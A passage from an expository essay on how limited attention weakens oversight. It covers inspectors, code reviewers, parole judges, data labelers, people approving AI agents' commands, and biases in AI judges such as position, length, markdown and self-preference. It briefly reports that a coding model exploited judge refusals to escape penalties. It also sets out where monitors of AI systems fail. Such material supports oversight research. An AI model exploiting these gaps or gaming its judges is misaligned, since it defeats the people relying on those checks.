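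More recent work has put greater weight on reluctance. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes an argument that much of the decline occurs because people shift strategy in response to their motivation and the effort involved. If that is right, some of the vigilance decrement may be the prevalence effect. A watcher who expects a signal every minute and sees one every ten minutes will learn that signals are rare and report fewer. But Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause as an open question after more than 75 years of research.

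These experiments also have limited bearing on code review. In a vigilance task the signal disappears quickly, so someone who misses it can't look again. A code change stays on the screen until the engineer moves on, so a tired engineer could in principle take longer.

### A food inspector's day

Food inspectors can also take longer, but they seem to do the opposite. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) studied 12,017 inspections of restaurants and other food businesses in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey by 86 inspectors. They compared each inspector's visits to a business only with that inspector's other visits to the same business, which removes any lasting difference between strict and lenient inspectors or between clean and dirty kitchens.

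Ibanez and Toffel found that inspectors cited 3.73% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day. The average inspection finds about 2.4 violations, so after three hours inspectors cited roughly one fewer violation for every four inspections. Their visits also got 3.1% shorter with each hour already worked, but they cited fewer violations per hour on site too, so shorter visits explain only part of the decline. There was no clear sign that longer breaks weakened the effect.

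Separately, citations fell by 5% when an inspection might run past the inspector's usual finishing time. These visits were 4.3% shorter, and citations per hour barely changed, which suggests that the inspectors wanted to go home but were still just as able to spot violations.

In a 2017 draft, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel found that businesses with more past violations were, if anything, inspected slightly later in the day, which would hide the effect of fatigue. This is evidence against the rival explanation that inspectors cite fewer violations late in the day because they leave the cleanest kitchens until last. The study's main weakness is that nobody knows how many violations each kitchen had. Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors overlook violations but never invent them, because a citation needs evidence.

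Inspectors also cited more violations after visiting a business with poor results. Each extra violation at the previous business raised citations at the next by about 1.7%, and a marked deterioration at the previous business raised them by about 8%. Ibanez and Toffel found no corresponding drop after a business that had improved a lot. A drop would be expected if inspectors were rationally using each business to judge how common violations currently are and how hard to look for them at the next.

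### The order of the files

GitHub and most other code review tools list changed files alphabetically. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, examined 219,476 sets of proposed changes to Java projects on GitHub and found that files near the top of the list received more comments. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) reanalyzed the data and estimated that the number of comments fell by about 16% with each successive file.

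Comments are a poor measure of what reviewers catch, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 106 developers to review five short files, with one defect in the first and another in the last. About half the developers saw the two defective files swapped. One defect was a condition that left out a case described in the documentation, and 61% of developers found it in the first file but only 36% in the last. The study's headline figure for this drop is 64% lower odds, which is easy to misread as a 64% lower chance. The other defect was a missing "break" statement, a common mistake in Java. 52% of developers found it in the first file and 43% in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

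Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the first defect takes more mental effort to find because the reviewer must compare the code with its documentation, while a missing "break" is a familiar pattern. That explanation would fit a theory in which reviewers ration their attention, but developers found the two defects about equally often overall, and the experiment is too small to show that position matters more for one than for the other. Shape of Code combined the two defects and found that placing a defect in the first file helped reviewers find it about as much as three years of Java experience did, although position and experience together explained almost none of the variation in who found what.

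Developers kept the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. When Fregnan and colleagues asked them afterward, 73% said the file's position had not affected whether they found the documentation defect.

The consequences of file order look small in real projects. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, followed 756,814 files from 182 projects to see whether the next change to each file was part of a bug fix. This was true of 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth, and the overall link with position was very weak. The measure is crude, because it counts more than half of all the files as buggy and so must pick up a lot besides reviewers' mistakes. The number of files had a clearer effect on attention. Each additional file lowered the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%.

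### The parole judges

In a famous but disputed study of tired decision-makers, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analyzed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a meal break. The proposed explanation, as Ibanez and Toffel summarize it, is that repeated decisions tired the judges, so they defaulted to the status quo and kept the prisoner in prison.

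Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected that the cases did not come up in random order. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. These prisoners are less likely to get parole at any time of day. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted.

Glöckner (2016) raised a different problem by simulating judges who never get tired. Granting a request takes longer than refusing one. Suppose a grant takes seven minutes, a refusal takes five, and a judge has six minutes left before lunch. A judge who can guess the outcome of the next case will start it only if it looks like a refusal, so any ruling made in those six minutes will be a refusal. Glöckner showed that a little planning like this can produce a fall in the share of requests granted about as large as the one seen in real judges. Some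 of the fall appears even without planning, because only sessions full of quick refusals fit in enough cases to have a late one.

So the drop in the records is real, but its size doesn't measure the effect of hunger or fatigue. Either could still have a smaller effect. Testing for that would require judges who hear cases in random order and can't choose when to stop.

### People who label data for AI

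There is little direct evidence about the people whose labels train AI systems. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row.

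But this happened over weeks, and the later batches coincided with tests and the end of term. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets they labeled more than a day apart. Students who labeled a tweet within the same minute may well have been sitting together, so their near-perfect agreement may not reflect better judgment. Working faster made no clear difference.

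*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) comes closer to RLHF, because its 15 raters compared pairs of outputs over long sessions. On the study's own measure, quality fell by 0.08 an hour among raters who simply picked the better output, 0.06 among those who used a five-point scale, and 0.03 among those who used the paper's proposed method. Each group had five people, so one careless rater could account for the differences. According to *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), boredom and fatigue may worsen labels in the second half of a task, but that study did not test for either.

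Most preference data can't show how fatigue affects raters' judgments, because it rarely includes how long a rater had been working, when they took breaks or how heavy their workload was. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesizes, without data of its own, that fatigue could bias reward models. If tired raters make errors in random directions, collecting more labels averages the errors out. But if fatigue pushes most raters the same way, perhaps toward whichever answer looks more finished, the average keeps the bias and the reward model learns it.

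### Can a rising attention cost explain the rest?

On its own, rational inattention predicts the effects of rarity, low stakes and tight time limits, but not that people will do worse later in the day or further down a list. The natural fix is to let λ, the attention cost, rise as people work. The table shows how this affects the engineer in the approve-or-reject example, whose attention cost was 5.

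| Attention cost (λ) | Sound changes approved (5% defective) | Defects approved (5% defective) | Sound changes approved (15% defective) | Defects approved (15% defective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89% | 48% | 35% | 6% |
| 6 | 91% | 62% | 25% | 5% |
| 8 | 96% | 86% | 7% | 2% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

As an engineer tires, they drift toward the verdict that would be best if they couldn't inspect the change. That verdict is approval when 5% of changes are defective and rejection when 15% are, so fatigue doesn't always make them more lenient. This could explain why tired inspectors let things pass while tired judges refuse parole, if that second effect is real. A tired engineer reviewing an AI agent with a good record would drift toward approval.

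As checking takes more effort, reviewers should also cut back on low-stakes checks first, because those are less worth the effort. The inspectors' results lean that way. Each hour of earlier work reduced citations for minor violations by 4.3% and for critical ones, which contribute more directly to illness, by 2.9%. The prospect of finishing late reduced citations for minor violations by 6.3% and had no detectable effect on critical ones. In both cases, the difference between minor and critical violations is too small to rule out chance.

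If λ can rise whenever performance falls, the theory will fit any decline, so this repair needs a separate test, such as raising the reward late in a session. The higher reward should restore much of people's accuracy if paying attention has only come to take more effort, but not if they have lost the ability to concentrate. The theory explains the end-of-shift effect more convincingly, because λ has an obvious reason to rise when more time spent inspecting would cut into the inspector's evening.

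Explaining the effect of file order requires a further assumption, that reviewers follow the order they are given. A reviewer whose attention will run out should start with the riskiest file, regardless of alphabetical order. Some do something similar. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which 45% of reviewers departed from alphabetical order, often to begin with the largest changes. In their own earlier survey of 1,355 developers, only 10% thought alphabetical order was best. Reviewers who follow it anyway may be avoiding the effort of choosing, since they would have to read some of the files to work out which is riskiest. Whoever names the files or designs the list therefore has some influence over which defects get through.

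## How people review the work of AI systems

People who review AI systems have the same limits as inspectors and radiologists. Their work differs because an AI system may make so few mistakes that most checks find nothing, and because it can produce far more than anyone has time to read.

### Paying someone to find rare errors

Suppose a firm pays a reviewer only for errors caught, and the reviewer values the effort of checking one output at $1. If one output in ten is wrong, the reviewer has to check ten outputs, on average, to catch one error, so the bonus per error must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. If one output in a hundred is wrong, the bonus must be at least $100.

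The firm pays the bonus of 100 only once per hundred outputs, so checking still costs 1 per output on average. The firm has to pay more if it can see whether the final output is correct but not whether the reviewer corrected it. It then has to pay for correct outputs, and a reviewer can collect most of that pay by passing on the AI's outputs unchanged.

Let $p$ be the AI's error rate and $R$ the payment for each correct output. A reviewer who checks everything and fixes every error earns $R-1$ per output, after effort. A reviewer who checks nothing earns $(1-p)R$ on average. Checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if

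$$R-1 \ge (1-p)R, \qquad \text{or} \qquad R \ge \frac{1}{p}.$$

The firm now pays for every correct output, and the payment is still 10 when one output in ten is wrong and 100 when one in a hundred is.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton, the business school where both are professors, a firm may respond by delaying its use of advanced AI, relying on AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) had similarly concluded that a firm wanting its staff to make an effort is more likely to invest less in the AI's reliability.

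Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of a broader one. In their model, the reviewer chooses an effort level $e$ and catches an AI error with probability $q(e)$, so the final output is correct with probability $1-p(1-q(e))$. They prove that if pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, sustaining a given level of effort requires an expected payment of at least

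$$\mathbb{E}[W] \ge \frac{C}{p},$$

where the constant $C$ depends on the effort the firm wants. More elaborate rules don't avoid the problem. Spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers all depend on whether outputs are correct, and the pay they require still grows without limit as errors become rarer. The guaranteed growth is slower, though, in proportion to $\log(1/p)$ for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk.

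The result depends on pay never being negative. If the firm could fine the reviewer 100 for each wrong output they missed, a wage of 1 per output would be enough at an error rate of one in a hundred. But few people would accept such a job, especially since even a careful reviewer misses some errors.

Firms will therefore skip some checks that are worth making. In the simple example, one output in a hundred is wrong, so each check prevents 1% of an error's cost on average. Checking is worth the effort if an error costs more than 100, but a firm that has to pay 100 per output will want the checks only if an error costs it more than 10,000.

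*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives the incentive argument some experimental support. It traces much of people's overreliance on AI to a lack of reward for checking it. Without that reward, people accepted recommendations even when their own judgment would have been better. Bonuses that varied with the AI's confidence improved how well people and AI performed together. The bonuses also made the work more demanding, so people completed fewer tasks. Some people relied less on the AI even where it was clearly better than they were.

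### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment by Dell'Acqua, is the best-known test of whether good AI makes people careless. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge which of 44 job applicants were good enough at math to interview. The applications came from a survey that had measured people's math skills, so each decision had a right answer. Recruiters received either no AI recommendations or ones that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. They knew how accurate their AI was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accurate decisions.

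| AI recommendations | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| Always right | 18.8 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% tool, who spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. The weaker tool seems to have made recruiters more attentive, and there is little sign that the stronger one made them less attentive.

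The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The one-point difference between the two tools could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker tool did better by a margin at the edge of statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, adds that the instructions praised the two tools in different words and gave different accuracy figures for them, so the wording could have caused the difference.

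Collins also points out that the recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation from the 85% tool. They overrode it often enough to lower their accuracy to 74%, so on this task they would have done better to check less.

### When advice makes people stop reading

Dell'Acqua assumes that a recruiter either spends a fixed amount of effort to learn the truth about an applicant or relies on the AI. The recruiter can then make perfect decisions with a useless AI, because they check every applicant, but with a fairly good AI they skip some checks and repeat its mistakes.

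The conclusion changes if people can choose how closely to check, as in models of rational inattention. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that when only two states of the world matter, such as a code change being sound or defective, AI advice never lowers the average quality of a person's decisions. They measure quality by the decision's payoff, without deducting anything for the effort of checking, and they assume the person knows how reliable the advice is.

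The engineer from the approve-or-reject example shows why. They read a change until the chance of a defect either falls to 2.8% or rises to 20.4%. Suppose 10% of changes are defective, and a free AI scanner sorts them into two equal groups, one with a defect rate of 2% and the other with 18%. The engineer approves the first group unread and reads the second until reaching the usual cutoffs. Defects approved per 1,000 changes fall from 16 to 12, even though the engineer no longer reads half the changes. This is because advice stops the engineer from reading only when it leaves them at least as certain as their own reading would have.

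The same scanner leads the engineer to reject slightly more sound changes, 344 per 1,000 instead of 327. In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) prove a similar result for a simpler two-state problem, where advice from an accurate machine always improves a person's overall accuracy but can make one kind of error more common. The advice can also increase the person's effort, and does so when they are most pressed. For example, an engineer facing a 2% defect rate reads nothing, but would start reading if a scanner flagged a small group of changes with a 10% defect rate.

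Advice can do harm when there are three possible states. Chen and colleagues give the example of a clinician deciding whether to treat a patient. Of every ten patients, one has a severe illness and would gain 3 from treatment, three have a mild illness and would gain 1, and six would lose 3. Without AI, the clinician runs some tests and, according to the formula for the optimal policy, treats 86% of the severe cases, 44% of the mild ones and about 1% of the patients whom treatment would harm.

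Now an AI identifies every severe case, and the clinician treats those patients immediately. Among the rest, treatment harms twice as often as it helps, and the possible gain is too small to justify testing, so the clinician treats none of them. The average benefit per patient falls from 0.364 to 0.300, but the clinician is better off because the effort saved on tests is worth more to the clinician than the lost benefit.

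In this case the same tests had served two purposes, and the AI took over only the more valuable one. Similarly, if a scanner finds every critical vulnerability, people might stop reading the code themselves and miss the lesser vulnerabilities they used to find.

Advice can also redirect attention. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a reviewer sorts cases into three important categories and one routine category. A correct answer is worth 30 for an important case and 5 for a routine one. Without advice, the reviewer ignores the routine category. If advice makes that category look more likely, the reviewer starts considering it and puts less effort into telling the important categories apart. The loss is small, about 0.6% of the average payoff.

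A person's beliefs before checking affect how good their decision is after they have done whatever checking is worthwhile. If decision quality is a convex function of those beliefs, no advice can lower it on average; otherwise, some advice will. Proofs like these show that advice can do harm, but not how often real AI advice does.

### More work than anyone can read

The models above assume that a reviewer can look at each case if it seems worthwhile. That gets harder as AI increases the amount of work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studies a company with a "2x mandate", an order to double output. If developers under such an order submit twice as many pull requests (proposed code changes) but review hours don't double, each change gets less human attention.

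The damage from less thorough review can be hard to see. If developers kept reverting the same share of changes, that would be some reassurance about obvious failures, but less about security. Teams revert a change when someone notices a problem, so undiscovered vulnerabilities don't affect that share.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests written by AI agents in popular GitHub projects and found that about 61% had no recorded review. Agents also wrote 72% of the review comments on these pull requests. Some maintainers may have read a pull request without commenting, so the share that nobody looked at is at most 61%.

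Whether people review code may depend more on the volume of work than on who wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at repositories belonging to 224 organizations that develop AI. Reviewers checked a smaller share of AI pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very prolific people probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", people who direct many agents, the share reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

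Once people start reviewing AI code, they may put more work into it than usual. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI code than for human code. Reviewers may be concentrating their effort on the changes that seem to need it, or AI code may need more correction.

Reviewers also use AI to decide where to look. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. A quarter used it to prioritize changes within a pull request, and 13% used it to choose among pull requests. Reviewers who rely on AI to set these priorities can miss the same problems it misses.

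### Clicking "approve"

Permission prompts require users to make many small decisions instead of a few large ones. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, as noted earlier, and the newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier figure of 93%. The rise could mean that people have become less careful or that the agent now proposes fewer bad commands. Approval rates alone don't show which, because they don't measure how many commands were dangerous.

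According to the software vendor Hyrax's account of an Anthropic test, testers saw 1,053 dangerous commands and blocked 143 of them, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These figures are much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate. If ordinary users are like the testers, they approve 86% of dangerous commands and 97% of commands overall, so an approval reduces the odds that a command is dangerous by only about a tenth. However, people may protect their own computers more carefully than a test system.

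Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the problem to "approval fatigue". Fatigue could explain the decline over a session, but someone who has just seen 50 harmless prompts also has reason to expect the next one to be harmless. The test would need to vary the number of dangerous commands to distinguish fatigue from this expectation.

### What developers look at instead

Interviews give a better idea of what people check when they can't check everything. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, and so did the researchers.

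These developers mostly reviewed an agent's results and rarely watched it work. How closely they reviewed the code depended on what it was for. One developer who worked on a large existing system read and approved every line. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration.

The researchers identified four shortcuts. Developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, and they took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries, lists of functions and the agent's explanations for anything that looked odd. When the agent used a programming language or library they didn't know, they tended to trust the agent. One developer also felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers.

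The first three shortcuts save effort by replacing the code with something easier to read. But the agent often produces the replacement too. It helps draft the plan, writes the summary and sometimes writes the tests, so the same mistaken assumption can appear in all of them. Agreement between two agents is similarly weak evidence if both tend to make the same mistakes.

Developers have the most to learn from checking an agent's work when that work is unfamiliar to them, but that is also when checking takes the most effort. One participant shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Reading every line does little to catch mistakes if the reader can't recognize them.

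*Looks Fine to Me*, an interview study of 12 regular users of generative AI (eight of them students), found that repeated success made people check less. Some checked only that the agent had finished and the program ran. Several didn't realize they had stopped paying attention until something went visibly wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some had a defect that made a check fail, and some had a defect that passed every visible check. Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, either because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the problem or because they misread the evidence. Training on verdicts like these would penalize visible failures but do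 little to discourage silent ones.

### A simulation of too many requests

If every request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, sending a person more requests could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this for an AI coding agent. A guard (a program that uses fixed rules and a language model) gives each proposed action a risk score and escalates it to a person if the score is high enough. After $\ell$ reviews, the person catches a dangerous action with probability

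$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\ \ell - C)\big),$$

where $C$ is the person's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points with each further review, reaching a floor of 20% at the 65th.

| Capacity (reviews) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
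|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that escalates too few actions lets its mistakes through, but escalating too many tires the reviewer. With a capacity of 25, escalating 64% of actions lets through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when the guard escalates everything.

Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than basing it on measurements, and says that the result follows directly from the assumption. The data were 125 actions, chosen to be hard and labeled by Turan alone. Two-thirds of them counted as dangerous, whereas most real permission prompts are probably harmless, so the 64% figure doesn't show how much a real system should escalate.

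The result also depends on the order of the requests. In this model, an extra review only worsens the reviews that come after it, and even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of dangerous actions. If the riskiest actions came first, escalating everything would never be worse than escalating less. Reviewers can choose the order when they check a day's finished work, but not when they approve actions as an agent proposes them.

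### Delegation or neglect?

Selective checking is arguably usually efficient delegation, since checking everything can cancel out the time that delegating saves. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes developers' shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to read, rather than as laziness. People seem to check more where it matters. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they reject permission prompts, and a bad plan can waste far more work than a bad command usually does.

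But neglect explains some of the evidence better. Anthropic's testers blocked far fewer dangerous commands late in a session, even though such commands are just as dangerous then as at the start. The programmers who missed silent defects but felt highly confident didn't know the risk was there, so they couldn't have weighed it and accepted it.

Checking less can also make later checks harder. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who rely on AI for long periods lose the skills they need to oversee it. They also warn that developers may then train systems on the resulting careless feedback. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and the size of the effect on experienced reviewers remains uncertain. If they are right, checking less could be a bad policy over several years even if it saves time on every task.

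Researchers can't distinguish delegation from neglect using approval logs alone, because in both cases reviewers approve a lot of work without reading it. Chen and colleagues recommend also recording what people do before they decide, such as running tests, opening files or searching for evidence. Researchers could then raise the defect rate or the stakes, tell reviewers about the change, and see whether they check more. Someone who is delegating sensibly should check more, especially the aspects of the work where the risk has risen.

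Auditing a random sample of the work that people approved without reading would be more direct. If the defects did too little harm to justify the effort of finding them, skipping the check was reasonable. The audit has to count the harm to everyone, because skipping checks can make sense for the engineer and still let through defects that users would have wanted caught.

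## What automated overseers overlook

When people can't read everything an AI system produces, developers often have a second AI system read it for them. An AI judge can read many code changes in the time an engineer reads one, and it doesn't tire. But it still can't check everything, and it can make the same mistake thousands of times in a row.

### What attention costs an AI judge

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers pay for each one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

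If Fable 5.2 judges a 3,000-token code change, the verdict costs about 4 cents after 500 tokens of reasoning and about 22 cents after 5,000. Both are much cheaper than an engineer's time, but training might take a million verdicts, which would cost $44,000 with the shorter reasoning and $224,000 with the longer. Scoring ten rubric criteria with a separate call for each would raise either total about tenfold.

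Attention still has a price, λ, when an AI judge takes over, but the developer pays it in money instead of effort and usually decides how much to buy before seeing any of the cases. A judge capped at 500 tokens has to give its verdict within that limit even if it notices something odd, whereas an engineer could spend longer on that one change.

The judge is also limited to its context, the text it can take in at once, which often contains only what the developer puts there. An engineer who suspects a flaw can open another file, but a judge that receives only the changed lines can't find a vulnerability that depends on code elsewhere, however long it reasons. The judge's rubric also stays the same until someone rewrites it, whereas an engineer who has just read about a break-in will probably check security more carefully that day.

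An AI judge has the advantage that it doesn't get tired as the day goes on, but its consistency can make its mistakes more damaging. Suppose an engineer and an AI judge each miss 20% of vulnerabilities. If the engineer's misses come from passing lapses in attention, the engineer will catch a coding agent's recurring mistake about four times in five. The judge's misses might all be of one kind, such as flaws that span two files. The judge would then never catch an agent that makes only that kind of mistake, no matter how many verdicts it gave.

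### Position, length and formatting

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described three biases in AI judges, which favored answers in certain positions, longer answers, and answers they had written themselves. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) recounts this and later research, including a 2024 test of six biases that found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons. Reward models also favored longer responses.

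The order in which responses appear still affects many judges' choices. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) showed judges the same two responses in both orders. When asked which response was more relevant, the judges picked whichever came first both times in 17.9% of comparisons and whichever came second both times in 2.9%. Random inconsistency would have made those two shares about equal. The judges favored the first response on every criterion and in all five languages tested, but the effect was much weaker for naturalness than for relevance.

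*Judging the Judges* (2026), on the other hand, found almost no position bias in five judges and credits better training since the early studies. The two papers used different models and materials, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A developer can also cancel a preference for one position by asking twice with the order swapped. That doubles the bill, and if the judge picks the first response both times, the result is a tie rather than a judgment about which response is better.

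Length bias varies even more. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favored longer responses 11.3 points more than people did and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more, while two small models favored them slightly less. Leaving out the three judges with the lowest validity raised the average bias from 4.7 points to 6.5, so the better judges in this group were not less biased. Most of these judges are small or older models. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that length was a bigger problem than position among judges that handle both images and text.

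Formatting may now matter more than either. *Judging the Judges* gave its five judges pairs of responses with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five judges, from three companies, preferred the markdown version between 73% and 97% of the time. In a small human comparison on a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred it 57% of the time on average.

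A reward model fitted to verdicts like these would learn the preference. Under the formula that links verdicts to scores, a judge that picks markdown 97% of the time gives markdown a bonus of about 3.5. In the earlier coding example, a clear explanation got a bonus of only 1.1, even though clear explanations have some value.

Judges also favor fluent writing and an authoritative tone, according to studies cited in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026). They may ignore logical errors in an argument and check only whether the final answer is right, a bias that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* lists as "fallacy oversight". A judge with this bias would approve an agent's code fix that works in the tested cases but relies on reasoning that fails in others.

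An automated judge may favor markdown and miss a broken argument because its attention is limited, and bullet points are easier to see than flaws in reasoning. But it may also favor markdown because its training rewarded that preference, which would then persist even with unlimited attention. More reasoning should therefore help a judge catch flaws it would otherwise overlook, but do little to change a learned preference.

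### Longer work

The order in which a judge sees two long outputs can strongly affect its verdict. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) had judges compare pairs of long outputs, then compare them again with the order swapped. On one dataset, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picked the same position both times in 55.6% of pairs, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had flipped a coin for each verdict.

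Length may not have been the cause, because the rate differed a lot between models and datasets, and outputs of similar quality are hard to separate at any length. A cleaner test would plant the same defect in short and long versions of the same work and compare how often the judge finds it.

Some judges in the same benchmark refused to score certain material, mainly questions that touched on criminal law. If the developer discards every case that a judge refuses to score, the model receives no penalty for anything it does in them. Cursor's coding model exploited this kind of gap with its broken tool calls.

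### When the judge prefers its own work

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs over those of other models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) considers it especially worrying because it can directly undermine the evaluation. Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

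A model can prefer its own work without recognizing it if it judges the work by the same standards it used to make it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives AI models tasks from its staff's regular work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a round in which Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart crammed with information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. If a model crowds a chart because it treats more information as better, it will also rate the crowded chart higher, so asking it to review its own work adds very little.

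Other evidence points to a smaller effect. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models with different trained characters scored the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges favored stories from their own model family only slightly.

A preference for AI work isn't always a bias. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper in which an AI judge usually preferred AI-written reviews of unpublished papers to reviews by well-paid human experts. Former journal editors, who didn't know which reviews were AI-written, mostly agreed with the judge. Comparing it only with other AI judges wouldn't have shown that people shared its preference. The editors aren't a perfect standard either, since *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites evidence that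 rich formatting and fake references sway people too.

### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are hard to judge because they have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

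The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores matched that choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and nearly all the other models were too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

An expert's verdict, which is right 77% of the time, gives a developer more than seven times as much information as a verdict that is right 60% of the time. If the two proposals are equally likely to be the better one, the expert's verdict carries about 0.15 nats of information about the answer, and the other carries 0.02.

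Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the top performers on general benchmarks for AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the test can't rank the models reliably.

The rubric told both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations relied on this anyway in 42% of cases, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions but 60% overall, which seems to imply that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, worse than guessing.

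So the judge focused on the wrong thing, and more effort doesn't reliably fix that. Baig and colleagues let models write roughly 500 to 5,000 tokens per judgment. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum, but it was the only model that improved both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, and models that changed more tended to score worse even after the researchers averaged the two orders.

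The strength of these results as evidence against AI judges depends on how reliable the experts are, since a model loses points whenever it is right and the expert is wrong. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and the 77% applies to pairs selected for being clear. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the models wrote little and couldn't search the web.

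Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* found that small changes to the evaluation setup could produce very different verdicts about the same kind of question. A developer who gets sensible answers with one prompt has therefore learned fairly little about how an LLM judge will behave with another.

### What a rubric leaves out

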